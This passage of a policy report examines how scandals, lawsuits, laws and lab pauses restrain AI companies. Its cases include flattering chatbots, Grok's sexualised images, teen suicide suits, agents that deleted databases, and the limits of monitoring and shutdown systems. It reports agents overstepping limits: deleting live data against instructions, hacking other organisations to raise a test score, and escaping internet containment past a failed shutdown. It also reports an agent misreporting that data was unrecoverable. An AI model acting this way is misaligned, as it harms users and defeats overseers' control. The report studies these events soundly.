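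| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Eight people killed by a user OpenAI had banned | About a week after the press report | OpenAI promised to alert police more often | No known reversal |

### When users complain

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users excessively and praised bad ideas, such as one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI said that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Three days after the release, OpenAI began to restore the old version. It also promised to block future launches over such behaviour.

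No court or regulator had time to intervene, so users' complaints deserve most of the credit. But customers do not always want restraint. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 that August, many users were upset, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, families had sued over the deaths of several users who had been talking to GPT-4o.

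Elon Musk's company xAI suffered little from a much uglier scandal. In July 2025 it instructed Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction that day, then launched a new model the next evening. Less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. On 19 September, ten weeks after xAI had dealt with the antisemitic posts, the European Commission asked X about them, according to IT-Online.

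In both cases the company could fix the problem overnight by restoring an old model or deleting a line of instructions. Public anger can be enough to get a company to make such an easy fix. These two cases cannot show whether it would have made either company give up a profitable group of users.

### Lawsuits and leaked documents

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their complaint that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's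 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI published a list of planned improvements on the day of the lawsuit and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive alerts about signs of serious distress. But the teenager has to agree to the link, so the controls help least in families where a child is hiding something. Two weeks later Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax other restrictions for adults, saying it had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

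The lawsuit gave journalists the conversations and threatened OpenAI with damages, so the effects of publicity and liability are hard to separate. OpenAI responded quickly even though a verdict could be years away, which suggests that publicity mattered more at first.

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, moved more slowly on a change that would lose it customers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to one of its characters. His mother sued that October, and Character.AI announced warnings and links to a suicide helpline the same day. More families sued over the following year. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Setzer case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI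 and six other companies.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it completed the change by 25 November. Two senators had proposed a national ban on such chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. A year of bad publicity had produced only milder measures, so legal pressure was probably decisive. The company said that less than 10% of its users were minors, which made its own restriction easier to accept. It agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

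On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that leaked internal rules allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta had already removed the passage after the reporter asked about it. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. On 29 August Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026, shortly before a trial over child safety in New Mexico, it also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls. The reporter's questions were therefore enough to make Meta change a written rule, but it suspended teenagers' access only when a trial was close.

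The victims in the Tumbler Ridge case were strangers to OpenAI. A shooter killed eight people in the Canadian town in February 2026, and the Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over violent conversations but had not told the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company. Within about a week OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police and to set up a direct contact with them, although no law had required it to report the account. The case is some evidence that scandal can protect strangers, at least when the deaths are horrifying enough to involve a government.

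### Grok and the governments

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and post the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, while LexisNexis (2026) reports the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million images of women and children in a similar period.

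The people in the photographs were often not Grok's customers, and many customers enjoyed the feature. The economic theory predicts a weak reputational penalty in such a case. On 6 January xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, and six days later Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

| Dates | Pressure on X | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 4 January | Mainly public criticism | Warned that it would punish users who made illegal images |
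| 5 to 9 January | The British regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation, and ministers threatened action | Let only paying subscribers create images by replying to Grok |
| 10 to 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California opened formal investigations | Stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers |

Criticism alone changed very little. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026), and the first limit came four days later. British ministers called it insulting because it turned the abuse into a paid service. The second limit came within five days of the first national block. So many governments acted in those five days that nobody can tell which mattered most. Britain could probably have hurt X more than Indonesia or Malaysia could. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block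 its site (National Technology News, *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*).

X's announcement also suggests that the law influenced its decision. X applied the limit on editing photographs everywhere, but it said it would stop Grok from generating new images of real people in underwear only where such images are illegal. If X had acted mainly to repair its reputation, it would have had less reason to vary the rule by country.

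Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards, but the investigations lasted longer. Ofcom welcomed X's changes on 15 January but kept its case open, and in February it had still not issued X a notice of contravention, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request*. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an EU case on 26 January. X had already made its main changes by then, so the threat of a penalty seems to have worked faster than a penalty could have.

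The fix was incomplete. In tests that Reuters published in early February, its reporters sent Grok photographs of themselves and said that the people shown had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images in response to most of their first batch of requests. The reporters were using Grok privately, so the results did not appear publicly on X. British law had a similar gap, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot that talks privately to one user.

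### The lawsuits of 2026

OpenAI now faces far more lawsuits than it did when the Raines sued. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for her death, alleging that it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

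Some of the victims never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the claim that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A woman has also sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, liability will do little to protect strangers, and customers are also less likely to protect them.

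Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's lawsuit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say it used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. These cases could make it riskier for a company to calm a scandal by promising safeguards, because it may have to defend the promise in court if the safeguards are easy to get around.

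Chatbot companies also have a weaker defence than social networks had. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. Verdicts in the grouped cases may still be some way off, since a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

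### How the deaths became law

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, grew out of these incidents. An analysis for the California Legislature described a 17-year-old in Texas whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to cut himself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

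The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a company to have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

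Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Raine's death helped revive many of its ideas. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", with Raine's mother at the ceremony. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill passed 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly.

Many of the new rules closely match conduct alleged in the publicised deaths. The bill's full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies from July 2027 to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, as Setzer's allegedly did, or discouraging a child from sharing safety concerns with an adult, as Raine's allegedly did. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a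 crisis line. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot must also forget past conversations and stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations in 2023 for a similar reason, because the chatbot behaved worse in long ones, but it could loosen its own limit after four days.

Other provisions require a company to assess and reduce wider dangers to children, including financial harm, discrimination and invasions of privacy, before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. It may not sell children's data from the chatbot or use what children say about themselves to target advertising. Outside auditors must begin checking compliance by 2029, though companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. These provisions come closer to advance control than anything in SB 243, but the company carries out the first assessment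 itself and needs no permit to release the chatbot.

The law protects adults very little, although several of the lawsuits concern adults, and it has no specific protections for people like Suzanne Adams. It also appears to contain a drafting mistake. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors without delaying the deletion, so they should lapse in January 2027, six months before most of their replacements take effect. The general suicide protocol stays in force.

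Industry groups tried to soften the bill and may have succeeded. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) called it a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators made changes. Legislators dropped punitive damages, a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, and a yearly public report on the audits, according to drafts collected by CalMatters. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the amended bill. OpenAI already had parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages, so the law may cost it less than it costs some competitors.

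Scandal did not produce a law everywhere. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a bill that failed in Alabama and another that Arizona's governor vetoed in 2026 after it passed both chambers. Law is also slow. OpenAI introduced parental controls less than six months after Raine died, while most of Adam's Law will start almost 27 months after his death. But these controls are optional and OpenAI can remove them, whereas from July 2027 every company that lets Californian children use a companion chatbot will have to offer similar controls.

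### Have the changes reduced harm?

The clearest improvement is the drop in Grok's public images. The New York Times found that their number fell sharply once X limited the feature to subscribers, even though critics had dismissed that limit as inadequate. The drop probably spared many people public humiliation, but the count doesn't include images that users made privately or with other software.

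The evidence on suicide is much weaker. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said that clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the test and the standard for a good answer. Better answers should help, but the comparison did not track what happened to users.

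Parental controls may do less than parents expect. A Washington Post columnist got around ChatGPT's controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Character.AI's ban is harder to judge, because a teenager who loses access may spend more time with friends or switch to another chatbot. Switching would be another case of displacement, this time by the user's choice.

SB 243 will produce some public data from July 2027, when companies must start reporting how often they refer users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the full effects of chatbots on children are unknown. Researchers could learn more by comparing California with states that have no such law, but suicide is rare enough that they would need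 several years of data on a very large number of teenagers.

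## What restrains AI agents and the laboratories that build them?

AI agents can delete files, send emails and spend money. Since 2025, they have destroyed customers' data and broken into other organisations' computers. Companies have kept selling them to a growing number of people. AI laboratories have shown more restraint in training new models, though no law forced them to.

### Deleted databases

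In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit agent that writes and runs code. He had told it to stop making changes, but it deleted his app's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, although he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company separated customers' test databases from their live ones, made changes easier to undo and added a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the live product.

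Replit redesigned its agent but did not slow down. In September 2025 it raised $250 million and launched a new agent that it said could work alone for up to 200 minutes.

In April 2026 another agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026), the agent tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that had broader permissions than PocketOS had realised. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it also destroyed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered its data and went back to using coding agents.

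TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase the data and the backups without asking for confirmation. Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS were all involved, so no single company took the whole blame, which probably reduced the damage to each one's reputation.

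Lemkin and Crane were both paying customers, the group a company should most fear angering. But many customers seem to find coding agents useful enough to accept the risk, especially if they can recover their data.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into other companies' systems to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Its targets included Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

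OpenAI slowed down again in August, when it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

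On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

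The public learned of the pause about five days after the incident, so an outcry over this failure cannot have started it. But OpenAI was already in trouble. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Australia had just revealed that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health-statistics site in June, which the company had not told the Australian authorities until September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI's staff may have been alarmed by the failed shutdown, but the earlier scandals made it much harder to carry on and hope that nobody found out.

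Politics may have mattered too. On 28 September, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI said it was delaying the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, although no law required the delay. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger that it would do things nobody had authorised.

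The controls that OpenAI added have lasted longer than the pause. Its most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate controls for research, use by its own staff and public release.

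These measures address what went wrong in September, when a person had seen the alert but the model kept running. OpenAI designed and operates them, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The strictest control cannot protect the public from a finished agent, because an agent that shops or books travel needs the internet.

### Did OpenAI's products slow down too?

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September, the same month as its longest announced pause in frontier training that autumn. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. At first only customers on more expensive plans could use them. Fortune reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, in competition with Meta's Muse agent.

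The gradual launch may have been partly a precaution, since starting with fewer users gives a company time to find faults. But OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui reports that in September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan so that it could keep serving existing ones. This limited deployment too, but for a reason unrelated to the safety worries at the time.

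Online shops may restrain AI shopping agents more than the agents' developers do. TechSpot reported in September that Amazon was blocking Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's. Amazon has commercial reasons to block them, because an agent that compares prices elsewhere does not view Amazon's advertisements.

OpenAI therefore responded to the failures in its laboratory by pausing work there, while sales of agents kept growing. A pause in training delays future income, but withdrawing Dots would have sent current customers to a rival. The incidents also involved experimental models, so OpenAI could reasonably think its released agents were safer. It had not shown this to any authority, because none had to approve them.

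### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

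This makes it the clearest case of a company acting on its own judgement, though by September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Its leaders had also just spent months watching OpenAI deal with similar failures.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the effect is small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers keep working on new methods during the delay, so the next model can make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

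The estimate covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger even if it barely changes that date.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to develop their successors faster and faster. Lifland's group expects the wait to have more effect than the training delay. The group predicts that if Anthropic kept it up, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the takeover of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

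The difference between 14 days and 60 shows how competition limits a company's own judgement. A laboratory that waits alone may fall behind, even if all the laboratories would prefer to go slower. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do. OpenAI's Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff in September, and the heads of several laboratories supported Amodei's call to slow down. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, and TechSpot reports that the calls for a slowdown had already helped trigger a lawsuit. The law can also discourage restraint by a single company, as it did when the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for limiting how Claude could be used.

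After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to Amodei at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes.

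### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic relies on its reputation for safety more than most of its competitors do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Employees tried to use the same pressure against military contracts, but here the company is using it against its rivals.

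A company that attracts people by being safe should have more to lose from being called unsafe. On 18 November a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its image to attract investors and staff. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

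The signatories disagree about much else. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who run AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that Guillaume Verdon, a prominent supporter of faster AI development, also signed. Their differences make them harder to dismiss as one faction, but also make it harder for them to agree on a remedy. The statement does not ask Anthropic to stop or change any particular deployment, so the company could not have satisfied its critics with the kind of quick fix that ended some chatbot scandals.

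Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the campaign came ahead of Anthropic's first public share sale, when investors were deciding whether to buy. The sale went ahead at $83 a share. Parekh (2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares dipped below that price in late November but reached $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, up about 8% on news of Amodei's essay. Many things move a newly listed share, so the dip is weak evidence of the statement's effect. The rise at least suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

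Amodei published his essay twelve days after the statement. He denied that his strategy means racing less careful developers to the finish, which responds to the critics' main charge. The delay ran from November, so it probably began before the statement and the critics are unlikely to have caused it, though they may have influenced how fully Amodei explained it. No other concession by Anthropic has been publicly linked to the statement.

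### What could a government stop?

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, it requires disclosure and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it requires disclosure and incident reports |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, but only after release |
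| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Yes, the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Yes, advanced models would need prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Yes, the government could block dangerous models |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The developer may also have to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore not require a developer to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody.

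The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the act that December. The signed law is close to California's, but it will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

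The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are separate from the rules on high-risk uses. They do not require developers to get a permit, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power covers only the European market, so it would not have stopped a research model in California from getting onto the internet.

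OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, but said that its older internal framework includes practices that go beyond them, which suggests that these laws are not its main restraint. The laws can still make voluntary promises more durable, because a company that breaks a safety procedure it has published under SB 53 can face legal penalties as well as damage to its reputation.

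The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, relies on promises. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it might lose the goodwill of an administration that also buys AI and chooses which companies to punish. An auditor could also find problems that the company would rather not know about or have on record.

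Three main proposals in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, much as California requires permits for driverless taxis. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it might be hard to predict which models the regulator would block. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

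The agent incidents helped put such proposals on the agenda. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that in August, after disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. By early December none of these proposals had become law. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training. Lifland expects officials to make contested decisions, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh their profits against the public's safety.

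### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government before the public.

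This was a request, and there is no public sign of a legal order behind it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They might well have taken these precautions without being asked, because a leak could also have harmed their own systems and customers.

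Public anger cannot explain the companies' caution either, since they acted before most people knew about the issue. The NSA did not need to threaten a scandal or go to court to be taken seriously. Both companies need the government's goodwill, and Anthropic had learned that year how much a dispute with the Pentagon could hurt it. An agency that relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government can act within days, but it may get only part of what it asks for.

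In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory is close to finding the same weaknesses, a pause would give defenders less time to replace vulnerable systems.

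## Does restraint driven by incidents address the right risks?

Most companies that have held back an autonomous system did so after a crash, a death or an embarrassing news story, although Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a disaster. Restraint driven by incidents works well if the events that outrage people also reveal the biggest dangers. Otherwise, fear of scandal may slow down systems that would save lives while doing nothing to restrain more harmful ones.

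### Why do some accidents alarm people more than others?

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues told volunteers that road accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The volunteers overestimated deaths from tornadoes and floods and underestimated deaths from diabetes and strokes, which kill far more people but seldom make the news.

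In *Perception of Risk* (Science, 1987), Slovic argued that the number of deaths explains only part of public concern. When people rated dozens of hazards, their answers mostly fell along two scales. One was dread, which was high for uncontrollable dangers that might kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for new dangers with invisible or delayed effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts mostly judged hazards by expected deaths.

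Slovic also explained that a small accident can have large consequences when people treat it as a signal of worse to come. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole American nuclear industry. A train crash may kill dozens of people and change little, because people know how trains work and don't expect the next crash to be far worse.

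*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how public discussion can make a danger seem larger or smaller than it is. After an accident, reporters, officials and campaigners decide which details to pass on, and their audience compares the story with what it already fears. Some people then stop buying the product, protest or demand new rules, which can harm companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

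Driverless cars score high on both of Slovic's scales because they are new and their passengers cannot take control. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, but Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) observe in *How safe is safe enough?* that none of the other deaths drew nearly as much attention as Elaine Herzberg's. They cite surveys in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a month after she died.

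Some of this extra alarm is reasonable. If software fails to recognise a pedestrian, every car running it may fail in the same way, whereas we can infer little about other drivers from a crash caused by a tired one. Slovic saw both wisdom and error in public attitudes to risk.

### How does alarm spread?

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how public fear of a danger can reinforce itself. A striking event starts people talking. Those who know little about the danger assume that their worried neighbours know more, and begin to worry too. People who doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As people hear more about it, they recall examples more easily and judge it more likely, so they talk about it more. Campaigners can drive this process deliberately by keeping a story in the news.

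Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but did not consider them threatening. In 1978 frightening newspaper stories led a resident, Lois Gibbs, to start a petition and go door to door. She later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Governor Hugh Carey, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency.

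In early 1980 a study found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Someone leaked it before other scientists had reviewed it, and the New York Times put it on the front page. Scientists later rejected the study, but by then President Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up old waste sites. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later research found no unusual pattern of illness among the residents.

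Love Canal may be less clear-cut than Kuran and Sunstein suggest. A study of a few hundred households can easily miss a moderate rise in a rare disease, and the EPA had begun drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity started. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that officials have neglected. The Cruise scandal combined unfair early reports with a serious omission for officials to discover.

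### Who gets the blame?

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, tested whether people blame a machine more than a human for the same driving mistake. In two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, each person read several short stories about mistakes that ended in crashes, with either human or automated drivers. Participants blamed the automated drivers more on average, although the result for simple mistakes in the larger experiment was inconclusive. Participants in that experiment also thought machines more likely than humans to make such mistakes, so they were not blaming the machines for falling short of high expectations.

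*Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,647 participants blamed autonomous vehicles more when they had no details of the accident. They also blamed the car company heavily if the vehicle was autonomous, but not if a human was driving. A driverless-taxi company may therefore face the most blame in the first hours after a crash, before anyone knows what happened.

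The pattern changes when a human shares control. Awad et al. (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. If only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever one it was. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in a study of 786 people but under 3 points in the largest study, with 2,000 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

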